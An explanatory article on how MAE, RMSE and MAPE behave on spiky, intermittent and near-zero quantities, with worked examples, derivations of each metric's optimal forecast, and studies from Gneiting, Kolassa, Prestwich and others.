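# How MAE, RMSE and MAPE mislead on spiky and near-zero quantities, and why smooth forecasts can win

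## What do MAE, RMSE and MAPE measure?

A forecast accuracy metric is a formula that compares a set of forecasts with the actual values and produces a single number, which people use to decide which forecasting method to trust. Three of the most common are the mean absolute error (MAE), the root mean squared error (RMSE) and the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). Each is zero for a perfect forecast and grows as forecasts get further from the actual values. The choice of metric often matters little for a quantity that changes gently and stays well above zero, but it matters a great deal for one with sharp spikes or values near zero. In those cases, the forecast with the best score may be flat, much too low or useless to the person who needs it.

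### Forecasts of several steps

A point forecast is a single predicted number for a future value, such as 14 kilowatt-hours (kWh) for tomorrow, rather than a range or a full probability distribution. The forecast origin is the last moment whose data the forecaster can use, and the horizon is how many steps past that origin the forecast extends. A multi-step forecast with horizon H consists of H numbers, one for each step from 1 to H. For example, in *A Physics-Aware Framework for Short-Term GPU Power Forecasting of AI Data Centers*, AlShaikh Saleh, Chawla and colleagues (2026) predicted the power draw of GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, over horizons of 5 to 80 minutes and ranked the competing models by mean squared error, MAE and RMSE.

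A single multi-step forecast is weak evidence of accuracy because its errors, one per step, all come from the same period, which may have been unusual. Evaluators therefore tend to forecast from one origin, move the origin forward, forecast again and pool the errors. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022), a tutorial on how such comparisons go wrong, describes this rolling-origin procedure as the more practical choice for most real applications.

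A single score can average a large number of forecasts. Neupane (2026), in *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City*, compared 24 forecasting set-ups on the daily consumption of 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq. He forecast the next 30 days for every home from each of 48 origins, spaced seven days apart, which makes 48 × 30 × 38 = 54,720 forecasts per set-up. A single MAE for the whole set averages over steps, forecast dates and homes, so readers can't tell from it which of these produced the errors. Neupane therefore reported scores for the next day, for days 1 to 7 and for days 1 to 30. A method can be good at predicting tomorrow's consumption but mediocre at predicting consumption four weeks from now, or the reverse.

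### The three formulas

Let *y* be an actual value and *ŷ* the forecast of it, and number the pairs from 1 to *n*, counting every step from every origin. The MAE is the average size of the errors, without their signs:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |y_i - \hat{y}_i|$$

MAE is easy to understand. Over the first seven days, the best models in Neupane's comparison had an MAE of about 5.5 kWh, which means their forecasts of a home's daily consumption were off by about 5.5 kWh on average. A naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same weekday of the previous week, had an MAE of 7.05 kWh.

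The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared errors, and the RMSE is its square root:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{MSE}}, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{(y_1 - \hat{y}_1)^2 + (y_2 - \hat{y}_2)^2 + \dots + (y_n - \hat{y}_n)^2}{n}$$

Squaring gives large errors extra weight. *Error measures*, a textbook chapter on demand forecasting, gives an example in which demand alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months and the forecast is always 11. Every error is 1, so the MAE and the MSE are both 1. Changing one of the 10s to 20 raises the MAE to 1.8 and the MSE to 9. This behaviour suits an evaluator who thinks that one error of 10 does more harm than ten errors of 1, but not one who regards the 20 as a recording fault.

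The main reason to report RMSE instead of MSE is that taking the root puts the score in the units of the data, not their square. The two rank forecasts identically when they cover the same set of errors, but an average of 38 separate RMSEs, one per home, can rank methods differently from the RMSE of all the errors together. Squared error is also a standard training loss. AlShaikh Saleh and colleagues, for example, start from a loss that averages the squared error over the steps of the horizon.

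MAE and RMSE share a weakness, which is that neither means much without the scale of the series. *Error measures* takes an MAE of 15: excellent if average demand is 2,000, poor if it is 30. A company that forecasts thousands of products cannot simply average such numbers, since the products with the highest sales would swamp the rest. The MAPE deals with this by dividing each error by the actual value before averaging:

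$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\left(\frac{|y_1 - \hat{y}_1|}{|y_1|} + \frac{|y_2 - \hat{y}_2|}{|y_2|} + \dots + \frac{|y_n - \hat{y}_n|}{|y_n|}\right)$$

A forecast of 10 for a demand of 8 is off by 25 percent, whether the unit is pallets or single screws. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* traces percentage errors to inventories with very high volumes, where they show the loss as a share of the total and are easy to communicate. A percentage error is undefined when the actual value is zero and can be enormous when the actual value is very small.

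### Who uses which metric

In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), the statistician Tilmann Gneiting reviewed the 2008 volumes of twelve journals in forecasting, statistics, econometrics and meteorology and found 208 papers that summarised forecast performance with an average score. Squared error, usually as MSE or RMSE, appeared in 177, absolute error in 51 and absolute percentage error in 17; some papers used more than one. The preference for squared error was strongest in econometrics and meteorology. In *Monthly Weather Review*, 58 of 63 such papers used squared error and two used absolute percentage error.

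Businesses tended to use other measures. Gneiting set out the results of four surveys of practitioners, by Carbone and Armstrong (1982), Mentzer and Kahn (1995), McCarthy and colleagues (2006) and Fildes and Goodwin (2007). The table gives the share of respondents who used each kind of error.

| Survey | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 27% | 19% | 9% |
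| 1995 | 10% | 25% | 52% |
| 2006 | 6% | 20% | 45% |
| 2007 | 9% | 36% | 44% |

The surveys had different respondents, which may explain part of the jump from 9 to 52 percent. Still, percentage error ranks first in all three later surveys. Gneiting presumes this is because business forecasts concern demand, sales or costs, none of which can be negative.

These figures are old, but MAPE is still used. *Delta-Based Target Reformulation for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting* (2026) describes it as widely used in the operational benchmarking of short-term load forecasts, and uses it alongside MAE to score forecasts of hourly electricity demand in Chandigarh, India. A percentage error is fairly safe there because a whole city's demand seldom comes near zero.

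The choice of metric doesn't always affect which forecasting method comes out best. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* cites experiments by Koutsandreas and colleagues in which, given a large sample, a wide variety of metrics agreed on which methods were consistently the best. Problems arise with particular kinds of data, which are common.

### Spiky and near-zero quantities

A spike is a short, sharp departure from the usual level of a series. Spikes are common in a single home's electricity use because the effect of a heater left on overnight or a week away isn't averaged out by thousands of other decisions, as it is across a city. In Neupane's data, most homes used between 5 and 50 kWh on most days, but the highest daily value was 178 kWh. Of the 70,718 daily readings, 424 were below 1 kWh, including 90 that were exactly zero, probably because the power was out or nobody was home.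 More than half of the homes had at least one such day.

Hourly readings are also lopsided. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Short-Term Household Electricity Load Forecasting* (Meyer, Zapata Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 300 homes in Germany and Britain. In its largest dataset, 254 homes in and around Edinburgh, the mean was 0.37 kWh per hour and the median 0.22, because a minority of heavy hours pulled the average up. Meyer and colleagues discarded MAPE because of the zero and near-zero values. Neupane also rejected it, because it is undefined on days without consumption.

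Electricity prices can spike, and they can also fall below zero. On 3 December 2026, during a *Dunkelflaute*, a spell with little wind or sun, the German price peaked at €994.19 per megawatt-hour and averaged €558.05 over the day, as Enkhardt (2026) reported in *Dunkelflaute lässt Strompreis auf Höchstwert von 994,19 Euro pro Megawattstunde steigen*. Between January and May of that year, the German exchange price was below zero for 242 hours, about one hour in fifteen, according to an analysis by the energy company 1Komma5° in ee-news.ch's *1Komma5°: 2026 auf dem Weg zum neuen Rekord bei negativen Strompreisen* (2026). A forecaster of German prices has to handle both extremes, and a percentage of a negative price has no sensible meaning.

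Spare parts are the clearest example of the problem because weekly sales are usually zero and every sale is a spike. A warehouse may sell none of a certain pump for five weeks, then four in one week, then none again. Forecasters call such a series intermittent, meaning it has many exact zeros between occasional positive values.

The power draw of AI data centres is a newer case. During the training of a large model, tens of thousands of processors compute in near lockstep, pause together to exchange results, then compute again. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *EasyRider*, estimate that a training job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating. Large clusters, they write, can shed 80 to 95 percent of their load in fractions of a second, and do so every few seconds. These spikes point downwards, towards zero. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a dataset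 of GPU power measurements, adds that grid operators care about when power is drawn and how fast the draw changes, as well as about the total. A forecast with the right average and no swings in it would leave out much of what they need to know. (The forecasts by AlShaikh Saleh and colleagues look minutes ahead, so they concern slower changes than these.)

### Three forecasts of one spike

A made-up series of eight values shows how the three metrics behave on data like these. The values could be one home's consumption in kWh over eight hours. They are all 2 except for a near-zero value at step 3 and a spike of 20 at step 5. Three forecasters each forecast all eight steps from the same origin.

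| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual value | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Forecast A | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Forecast B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Forecast C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Forecast A is exact except that its spike comes one step late. Forecast B repeats the usual level at every step. Forecast C repeats the lowest value in the series, which is far too low at seven of the eight steps.

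**Forecast A** is wrong at only two steps, by 18 each time. It is 2 at step 5, where the actual value is 20, and 20 at step 6, where the actual value is 2. Over the eight steps, the MAE is (18 + 18) / 8 = 4.50. Each squared error is 324, so the mean squared error is 648 / 8 = 81, and the RMSE is its square root, 9.00. The percentage errors are 18 / 20, or 90 percent, at step 5 and 18 / 2, or 900 percent, at step 6, so the MAPE is 990 / 8, or about 124 percent.

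**Forecast B** is off by 1.9 at step 3 and by 18 at step 5, which gives an MAE of 19.9 / 8 = 2.49. The squared errors are 3.61 and 324, their mean over eight steps is 40.95, and the RMSE is 6.40. The percentages are 1.9 / 0.1, or 1,900 percent, at step 3 and 90 percent at step 5, so the MAPE is 1,990 / 8, about 249 percent. (That the MAE and the MAPE of forecast B have the same digits is a coincidence of these numbers.)

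**Forecast C** is exact at step 3, off by 19.9 at step 5 and off by 1.9 at each of the other six steps. The errors sum to 31.3, so the MAE is 3.91. The squared errors sum to 417.67 and average 52.21, so the RMSE is 7.23. The percentage errors are 95 percent at six steps and 99.5 percent at step 5. They sum to 669.5, so the MAPE is about 84 percent.

| | MAE | RMSE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A (spike one step late) | 4.50 | 9.00 | 124% |
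| Forecast B (always 2) | **2.49** | **6.40** | 249% |
| Forecast C (always 0.1) | 3.91 | 7.23 | **84%** |

Forecast B, which contains no spike, has the lowest MAE and RMSE. Forecast C, which is close to zero at every step, has the lowest MAPE, and B has the highest. Forecast A never ranks first, and its MAE and RMSE are higher than even C's. Yet A is the only forecast that would have warned anyone of a spike of 20. A household that sized its battery by A would have had the right capacity but used it an hour late. A household that relied on B or C would not have prepared for a spike.

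## What kind of forecast does each metric reward?

A forecaster who knows the exact probability of every value a quantity might take next must still choose which single number to forecast. MAE, RMSE and MAPE each have their lowest expected score at a different point of the distribution, and these points can be far apart when the distribution is lopsided.

The eight values of the running example can serve as such a distribution. Let the next hour's consumption, *Y*, be 2 kWh with probability 6/8, 0.1 kWh with probability 1/8 and 20 kWh with probability 1/8. The forecaster knows these probabilities and has to forecast *Y* with one number, *x*.

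### The best answer under each metric

Under squared error the best answer is the mean, μ. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$E(Y-x)^2 = E(Y-\mu)^2 + (\mu-x)^2$$

(Expanding the square also gives a term containing E(Y − μ), which is zero because deviations from the mean average out.) The first part is the variance of *Y*, which does not depend on *x*. The second is zero at *x* = μ and positive everywhere else. In the example the mean is 32.1 / 8 = 4.01. In a real forecast the probabilities depend on what the forecaster knows at the origin, so the target is the conditional mean, the average of all possible future values given that knowledge.

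Under absolute error the best answer is the median. Imagine raising the forecast from *x* by a small amount *d*. Every possible value at or below *x* is now *d* further from the forecast, and every value above it is *d* closer. The expected error therefore changes by

$$d \times \left[P(Y \le x) - P(Y > x)\right]$$

Raising the forecast lowers the expected absolute error as long as more than half of the probability lies above it, so the best forecast is the median, which is 2 in the example. How far the values lie from the forecast does not affect this. If the spike were 2,000 kWh instead of 20, the mean would jump to 251.5 and the median would still be 2.

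The argument for percentage error is the same, except that a change of *d* now counts as *d*/*y*, so each possible value *y* is weighted by 1/*y*. The best forecast has half of the total weight on either side, which makes it the median of a distribution with density proportional to *f*(*y*)/*y*, where *f* is the original density. Gneiting derives this from a more general theorem: when a metric is multiplied by any weight that depends on the actual value, the best forecast is still the same statistic, such as the median, but of the reweighted distribution.

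In the example, the six values of 2 have a weight of 0.5 each, the spike of 20 has a weight of 0.05, and the single value of 0.1 has a weight of 10. That last weight is 77 percent of the total, so the reweighted median is 0.1. Reweighting always moves weight from large values to small ones, so the reweighted median can never be higher than the ordinary one. People who choose among methods by MAPE therefore tend to choose methods that forecast too low. *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection and model estimation* describes this bias as not generally known among practitioners.

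The constants 2 and 0.1 are forecasts B and C from the previous section. The table adds the mean.

| Constant forecast | MAE | RMSE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.01 (mean) | 4.00 | **6.07** | 575% |
| 2 (median) | **2.49** | 6.40 | 249% |
| 0.1 (reweighted median) | 3.91 | 7.23 | **84%** |

The mean has the best RMSE but the worst MAE, slightly worse than a forecast of almost zero. It also describes this household poorly, because the household never uses close to 4 kWh in an hour.

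Smoother distributions show the same order. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) uses a gamma distribution with density *y*e<sup>−*y*</sup>, a hump with a long right tail. Its mean is 2 and its median is 1.678. Dividing the density by *y* leaves e<sup>−*y*</sup>, whose median is log 2, or 0.693, so the forecast with the lowest expected MAPE is about a third of the mean. In *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, Rostami-Tabar (2026) plots a log-normal series, which has a heavier tail, and gets best forecasts of about 4.5 for MSE, 2.5 for MAE and 1 for MAPE. If a distribution is symmetric, its mean and median are equal, so MAE and MSE have the same best forecast.

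The choice of metric also matters when forecasts have to add up. If two shops have independent sales that both follow the gamma distribution above, the mean of their total is 4, the sum of the two means. But the median of the total is 3.672, while the two medians add up to 3.356. The gap is larger for MAPE, where the best forecast of the total is 2.674 and the best forecasts for the shops add up to only 1.386. Retailers usually insist that shop forecasts add up to the regional one. With sales like these, they can't also get the lowest possible MAPE at both levels.

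Statisticians have a word for the match between a metric and its target. A metric *S* is consistent for a target *T*, such as the mean, if forecasting *T* gives the lowest expected score whatever the distribution *F* happens to be:

$$E_F\,S(T(F), Y) \le E_F\,S(x, Y) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and every } F$$

Expected squared error is lowest when the forecast is the mean, expected absolute error when it is the median, and expected absolute percentage error when it is the reweighted median. Some natural requests have no matching metric. For example, a manager who asks for "the most likely value" is asking for the mode, and in general no metric has its lowest expected score there.

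### A statistician, an optimist and a pessimist

Gneiting ran a simulation to show what happens when an evaluator ignores all this. He generated a volatile daily asset value, *Y*, by squaring a random variable *Z* that follows a normal distribution with mean zero. The variance of *Z* changes from day to day:

$$\sigma_t^2 = 0.20\,Z_{t-1}^2 + 0.75\,\sigma_{t-1}^2 + 0.05$$

A big move on one day raises the variance on the next, so calm and turbulent spells alternate. The resulting values are never negative and average 1 over the long run. Most are small, with a few large spikes.

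Three forecasters predict the next day's value 100,000 times. The statistician knows the process and the current variance, and forecasts the conditional mean, σ². The optimist always predicts 5, and the pessimist always predicts 0.05. Gneiting scored them on four metrics. The fourth, relative error, divides each error by the forecast instead of the actual value. In the table, a percentage error of 1 means an error as large as the actual value.

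| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | **5.07** | 0.97 | 2.58 × 10⁵ | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 13.96 × 10⁵ | **0.87** |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | **0.96** | **0.14 × 10⁵** | 19.24 |

The statistician wins only on squared error. The pessimist, who knows nothing about the process, wins narrowly on absolute error and by a factor of 18 on percentage error. The optimist wins on relative error.

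The statistician's loss to the pessimist on absolute error is more surprising, since MAE has none of MAPE's trouble with small values. It happens because the distribution is so skewed. The median of *Y* on any given day, which minimizes expected absolute error, is 0.455σ², and the statistician's forecast of the mean is more than twice that. The pessimist's forecast is so close to zero that its error is nearly the full value of *Y* each day, which averages about 1.

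The optimist's percentage error is about 100 times the pessimist's, matching the ratio of their forecasts, 5 to 0.05. Both scores come almost entirely from days when the actual value was tiny. On those days the error nearly equals the forecast, so the smaller forecast scores better.

Gneiting then let the statistician, now called Mr. Bayes, choose a forecast to suit each metric. For absolute error, Mr. Bayes multiplies σ² by 0.455 and scores 0.86, well ahead of the pessimist. For relative error, he multiplies it by 2.366 and scores 0.75, ahead of the optimist. Percentage error has no best forecast, because the expected score of any positive forecast is infinite here (the next section explains why) and a smaller forecast always does better. Mr. Bayes settles on 10<sup>−10</sup> for every day, which uses nothing he knows about the data, and his mean percentage error falls from 258,000 to 1.00.

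### When zero is the best forecast

On an intermittent series, zero can be the best forecast under MAE. Suppose more than half of the values are zero and the rest are positive. Raising the forecast from 0 to some small number *x* adds *x* to the absolute error in every period without a sale and reduces it by at most *x* in each period with one. Periods without a sale are more common, so MAE goes up. The median minimizes MAE, and here the median is zero regardless of the size of the sales. Steve Morlidge makes the same point in Business Forecasting's *Forecasting Performance Evaluation and Reporting*, and adds that forecasting zero every period is probably wrong for inventory planning.

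The software company Lokad illustrates the problem with an item that sells one unit every three days on average. If demand follows a Poisson distribution, which describes independent sales at a steady rate, 72 percent of days have no sale. The two natural forecasts are zero and the true mean, 1/3.

| Forecast every day | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.333** | 0.444 |
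| 1/3 (true mean) | 0.478 | **0.333** |

The absolute error of the zero forecast is just the average demand. The mean forecast is off by 1/3 on 72 percent of days, which contributes 0.239, and the days with sales contribute the same again, because errors above and below the mean balance. For squared error, the formula given earlier applies: the mean scores the variance, which is 1/3 for this distribution, and zero scores that plus (1/3)². (Lokad's own figure for the mean forecast is an MAE of 0.44, which is its score on the exact sequence 0, 0, 1.)

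Lokad reports that in its benchmarks over dozens of retail stores, a model that always forecast zero usually won on MAE or MAPE, often by a wide margin. Lokad sells forecasting software and was arguing for its preferred metric, but the result is consistent with how these metrics are calculated for slow-selling products. A shop that computes its reorder point from a zero forecast may reorder only when the shelf is empty.

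Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2013), in *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting*, got the same result against methods that companies use. They simulated 100,000 periods in which demand occurred with probability 0.2, nearly always for a single item. The zero forecast had an MAE of 0.201. Croston's method, the standard technique for intermittent series, separately estimates the size of a sale and the gap between sales, then divides the size by the gap. It had an MAE of 0.318, and exponential smoothing, a running average that gives recent values more weight, had 0.321. MSE produced the ranking an inventory manager would want, with Croston's method first at 0.163, smoothing next at 0.169 and the zero forecast last at 0.202.

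When Prestwich and colleagues raised the probability of a sale to 0.5, the three methods all had an MAE of 0.50, differing only in the fourth decimal place. This also follows from the derivation. If demand is 0 or 1 with equal probability, every forecast between 0 and 1 has an expected absolute error of exactly 0.5, so MAE can't distinguish a good forecast from a bad one.

Modern Forecasting's *Are you sure you're precise?* points out that these effects matter when choosing between finished forecasts, not only in model training, as some forecasters assume. Choosing the method with the lowest MAE means choosing the one closest to the median, however it was trained. In its example, about 60 percent of the values are zero and the rest are sales of around 30. Over the last 50 values, a forecast of zero had a lower MAE than the average of the first 100 values (12.4 against 15.4) but a higher MSE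 (418 against 265).

### Announcing the metric or the target

Gneiting recommends that whoever commissions a forecast announce either the metric or the target beforehand. If they announce the metric, forecasters can work out the best forecast under it, as Mr. Bayes did. If they announce the target, such as the mean, the median or a quantile (the value that the outcome stays below with a stated probability), they then score the forecasts with a metric that is consistent for that target. He thinks it isn't meaningful to ask for "a forecast" and choose the metric later.

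Gneiting gives the example of the US Census Bureau, which planned to check its population estimates against the 2010 census with five accuracy measures, including RMSE and MAPE. He writes that the Bureau's scientists faced an impossible task in trying to minimise both at once, because the two have different targets. He suggests that political or administrative leaders tell the scientists which target to aim for.

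Stephan Kolassa's *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020) takes the argument further in a commentary on the M4 forecasting competition. M4 ranked entrants on 100,000 series by combining a scaled absolute error, for which the best forecast is the median, with a modified percentage error, for which the best forecast has no name and has to be found numerically. Entrants could submit only one number per future value, so the same number was scored on both measures.

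In a section he wrote for *Forecasting* (2020), an encyclopedic review by many specialists, Kolassa again argues that forecasters should start from a full distribution, even if their software only implies one. They should then decide which summary of it they need, and choose both the metric and the forecasting method to match. An evaluator who wants to use several metrics needs a separate point forecast for each, and Kolassa writes that it "usually makes no sense" to score a single forecast with all of them.

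That rule is stricter than Gneiting's, which allows several metrics as long as they are all consistent for the same target. Kolassa's co-authors don't all share his view either. Just before Kolassa's part of the review, Anastasios Panagiotelis advises anyone testing a new method to use a diverse set of error metrics. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* allows an exception when the application requires one forecast to do reasonably well on every measure. A company with a single sales plan for its warehouse, finance department and shops might need such a forecast, and would have to accept a compromise that is optimal for none of them.

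### Is the announcement enough?

*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) simulates the lifetimes of 10,000 products, each the sum of three random periods. The best forecaster knows the lengths of the first two periods and has the right distribution for the third, which averages one month. A pessimistic forecaster also knows the first two lengths but believes the third period averages half a month.

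When both forecasters report their means and the evaluator uses absolute error, the pessimist wins, 0.706 to 0.729. This is because the median of the third stretch is about 0.69 months, which is closer to the pessimist's 0.5 than to the correct mean of 1. If both report their medians instead, the better forecaster wins, 0.686 to 0.754. The better forecaster also wins, 0.987 to 1.229, if both report means and the evaluator uses squared error.

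But Taggart and colleagues' better forecaster had a perfect model, which real forecasters don't have. Infinitely many metrics are consistent for any one target. According to *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2019), they all rank two forecasters the same way if both have correct models without estimation error and one knows everything the other knows. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking generally depends on which consistent metric the evaluator picks.

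A small example shows how. Take a home whose expected consumption is 1 kWh on mild days and 10 on cold ones, with equal numbers of each. Anna forecasts 1 and 8, so she is too low on cold days. Ben forecasts 2 and 10, so he is too high on mild ones. Besides squared error, one metric consistent for the mean is QLIKE, which Gneiting discusses in connection with volatile asset prices:

$$\text{QLIKE}(x,y) = \frac{y}{x} - \log\frac{y}{x} - 1$$

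Compared with a forecaster who knows both means, Anna's expected squared error is higher by (0 + 4) / 2 = 2 and Ben's by (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. Expected QLIKE, which depends on ratios, is higher by 0.013 for Anna and 0.097 for Ben. Ben does better on squared error and Anna on QLIKE, although both metrics have the same target and both forecasters were told to aim for it. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) describes a similar reversal outside volatile prices and electricity, for forecasts of probabilities across several categories.

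Patton concludes that the user should name the exact metric, not just the target. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) also favours disclosing the metric beforehand, but calls the best choice among consistent metrics an open problem, except where the user knows the consequences of errors. Anna and Ben show that the choice matters a good deal for spiky quantities, because squared error mostly rewards accuracy on the high days, while QLIKE gives the low days as much influence as the high ones.

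Other researchers doubt that this changes much in practice. *Forecasting and loss functions* (1988) argued that a forecast has too many uses for its training to be matched to its evaluation, and that there was little evidence that matching would change how methods compare. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2021), the study by Koutsandreas and colleagues mentioned earlier, found only small discrepancies between error measures. Training a model on one measure and judging it on another also made an insignificant difference to final accuracy, according to the summary in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*.

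These findings are reassuring for comparisons of methods across a large and varied collection of series, but they don't carry over to spare-parts demand. Koutsandreas and colleagues looked at average ranks, which can hide reversals on particular kinds of series, and the gap between the mean and the median depends on how skewed the data are. In a simulation by Prestwich and colleagues, where four periods in five had no demand, the zero forecast ranked last under MSE and first under MAE.

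Announcing the metric also doesn't make its target useful. If a warehouse says it will score forecasts of its slowest-selling pumps by MAE, a competent forecaster will correctly submit all zeros. To decide how many pumps to stock, the manager needs a different target, such as a high quantile of demand chosen from the costs of running out and of overstocking.

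## Why does MAPE blow up when actual values are near zero?

MAPE divides each error by the actual value, so the same error becomes a larger percentage when the actual value is smaller. In the running example, forecast B's miss of 1.9 at the value of 0.1 counts as 1,900 percent, while its miss of 18 at the spike counts as only 90 percent. The first miss hardly matters to the household, but it makes up 95 percent of the total percentage error.

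MAPE also depends heavily on the exact size of the small value. A meter that shows 0.1 kWh may have measured anything from 0.05 to 0.15 kWh. B's MAPE is 499 percent if the true figure was 0.05 and 165 percent if it was 0.15, while its MAE is between 2.48 and 2.49 in both cases.

*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* points out that a model can forecast a value close to zero very accurately and still get a very high percentage error. For example, if a home used 0.01 kWh in an hour, a forecast of 0.05 kWh is 400 percent off.

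The same weighting has milder effects when no value is close to zero. Pratap (2026), in *Cap-Aware Boosting for Green Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting*, studied quarter-hourly prices on an Indian exchange for renewable power, which ranged from 411 to 10,000 rupees per megawatt-hour between January and mid-September 2026. An error of 400 rupees is 97 percent of the lowest price and 4 percent of the highest. Pratap's first model had a lower MAE during solar hours than at other times (338 rupees against 463) but a higher MAPE (11.5 percent against 7.5), because prices were lower during solar hours.

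### Why a larger test set may not help

It would be natural to expect a big enough test set to average out the occasional huge percentage. For many quantities it never does. Suppose the actual value *y* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the forecast is always 0.5, which is both the mean and the median. Counting only the actual values above some small cutoff ε, the contribution to the expected percentage error (with 1 meaning 100 percent) is

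$$\int_{\varepsilon}^{1}\frac{|0.5-y|}{y}\,dy = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon} - \ln 2 + \varepsilon$$

As the cutoff moves towards zero, the first term grows without limit and nothing offsets it, so the expected percentage error is infinite even though the forecast is never off by more than 0.5.

Any actual sample still has a finite average, but that average keeps rising as the sample grows. The smallest of *n* values is usually around 1/*n*, which acts as the cutoff, so the MAPE grows roughly as half the natural logarithm of *n*. A typical sample has a MAPE of about 250 percent with 100 values, 480 percent with 10,000, and 710 percent with a million.

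The random variation doesn't shrink as the sample grows either. A smallest value of 1/*n* has a relative error of about *n*/2, which adds about 50 percentage points to the average over *n* values. In about one sample in ten, the smallest value is less than a tenth of that size and adds more than 500 points. These figures are the same for a hundred values as for a million. Two evaluators who test the same forecast on equally large samples from the same source can therefore get very different scores.

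Whether the expectation is infinite depends on how often the quantity comes close to zero. de Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues (2016), in *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models*, worked out the exact condition. Cut the range from 0 to 1 into slices, with slice *k* running from 1/(*k*+1) to 1/*k*. Dividing by a value in slice *k* multiplies the error by between *k* and *k*+1. For a non-negative quantity, the expected percentage error is finite for every forecast if an exact zero has no probability and the following sum is finite:

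$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k \times P(\text{value in slice } k)$$

If either part of the condition fails, every forecast except zero has an infinite expected percentage error. For the uniform values above, the terms of the sum are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which add up to infinity. If the probability of a value below ε shrinks in proportion to ε² instead of ε, the terms fall off roughly as 2/*k*² and the total is finite.

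A quantity with positive probability density at zero therefore fails the test. Gneiting's simulated asset values fail it by a wider margin, because they are squares of a normal variable, which cluster near zero more than uniformly distributed values do. The gamma distribution from the previous section passes because its density falls to zero as the value approaches zero.

Recorded data are rounded, so a real test set without exact zeros always has a finite expected score, but that score depends partly on the precision of the measuring instrument. In the uniform example, the expected percentage error is about 160 percent if the smallest value on record is 0.01, and about 280 percent if it is 0.001. If a household replaced its meter with a more precise one, the percentage error of its forecasts could rise even if the forecasts and its consumption stayed the same.

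### Why low forecasts have an advantage

For a quantity that can't be negative, the lowest sensible forecast is zero, which always has an error of 100 percent. That is the largest percentage error an under-forecast can have, while an over-forecast's error has no limit. Kolassa's *Shortcomings of the MAPE* gives the example of an actual value of 1, where a forecast of 0 has an error of 100 percent and a forecast of 5 has an error of 400 percent. Hyndsight's *Errors on percentage errors* credits Armstrong with first pointing out, in 1985, that MAPE favours estimates below the actual values.

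MAPE counts equal errors above and below the same actual value equally. If the actual value is 10, forecasts of 5 and 15 are both 50 percent off. The asymmetry appears when errors are large compared with the actual value, because a forecast that can't be negative can be at most 100 percent too low but can be too high by any amount. In the running example, a forecast of zero at all eight steps would score 100 percent, which is better than A's 124 and B's 249.

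Kolassa and Martin (2011) illustrated the effect with a die in *Percentage Errors Can Ruin Your Day (and Rolling the Dice Shows How)*. Each roll stands for one period's demand, and the forecaster has to give the same number every time. The average roll is 3.5. The table gives the expected scores.

| Forecast for every roll | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 59% |
| 2 | 1.83 | **52%** |
| 3 | **1.50** | 61% |
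| 3.5 | **1.50** | 71% |
| 4 | **1.50** | 81% |
| 5 | 1.83 | 110% |
| 6 | 2.50 | 145% |

Forecasting 2, the reweighted median, gives the lowest MAPE. Even forecasting 1, the lowest possible roll, gives a lower MAPE than forecasting 3.5. When the forecast is 3.5, rolls of 1 account for 59 percent of the total percentage error, although they are only a sixth of the rolls.

The die is a good example because its distribution isn't skewed and none of its values are close to zero. Kolassa attributes the bias to the large spread of the rolls relative to their average. MAPE can therefore favour low forecasts even when the actual values are far too large to make the score explode. In its summary of the dice experiment, the software company SAS says that forecasters who are judged only on MAPE, and who can work out how to minimise it, will deliberately forecast too low, and the company may run short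 of stock.

### Exact zeros and negative values

When the actual value is exactly zero, the percentage error is undefined, even for a perfect forecast, which gives 0/0. For their proofs, De Myttenaere and colleagues set 0/0 equal to 1, so their version of MAPE assigns an error of 100 percent to a perfect forecast of zero.

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, tried four simple forecasting methods on three real series. Two of the series, Walt Disney's monthly stock returns and the monthly sales of a lubricant in large containers, contain exact zeros, and the tables of error measures were full of infinite and undefined entries. They stress that such series are not unusual. Yet MAPE had been the primary measure in the 1982 M-competition, an early contest between forecasting methods, and most textbooks recommended it.

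Negative actual values cause a different problem, because some versions of the formula, including the one SAS gives, divide by the actual value with its sign. If a price is −10 and the forecast is 10, the error is 20 / −10, or −200 percent, which lowers the average and makes a bad forecast look better than a perfect one.

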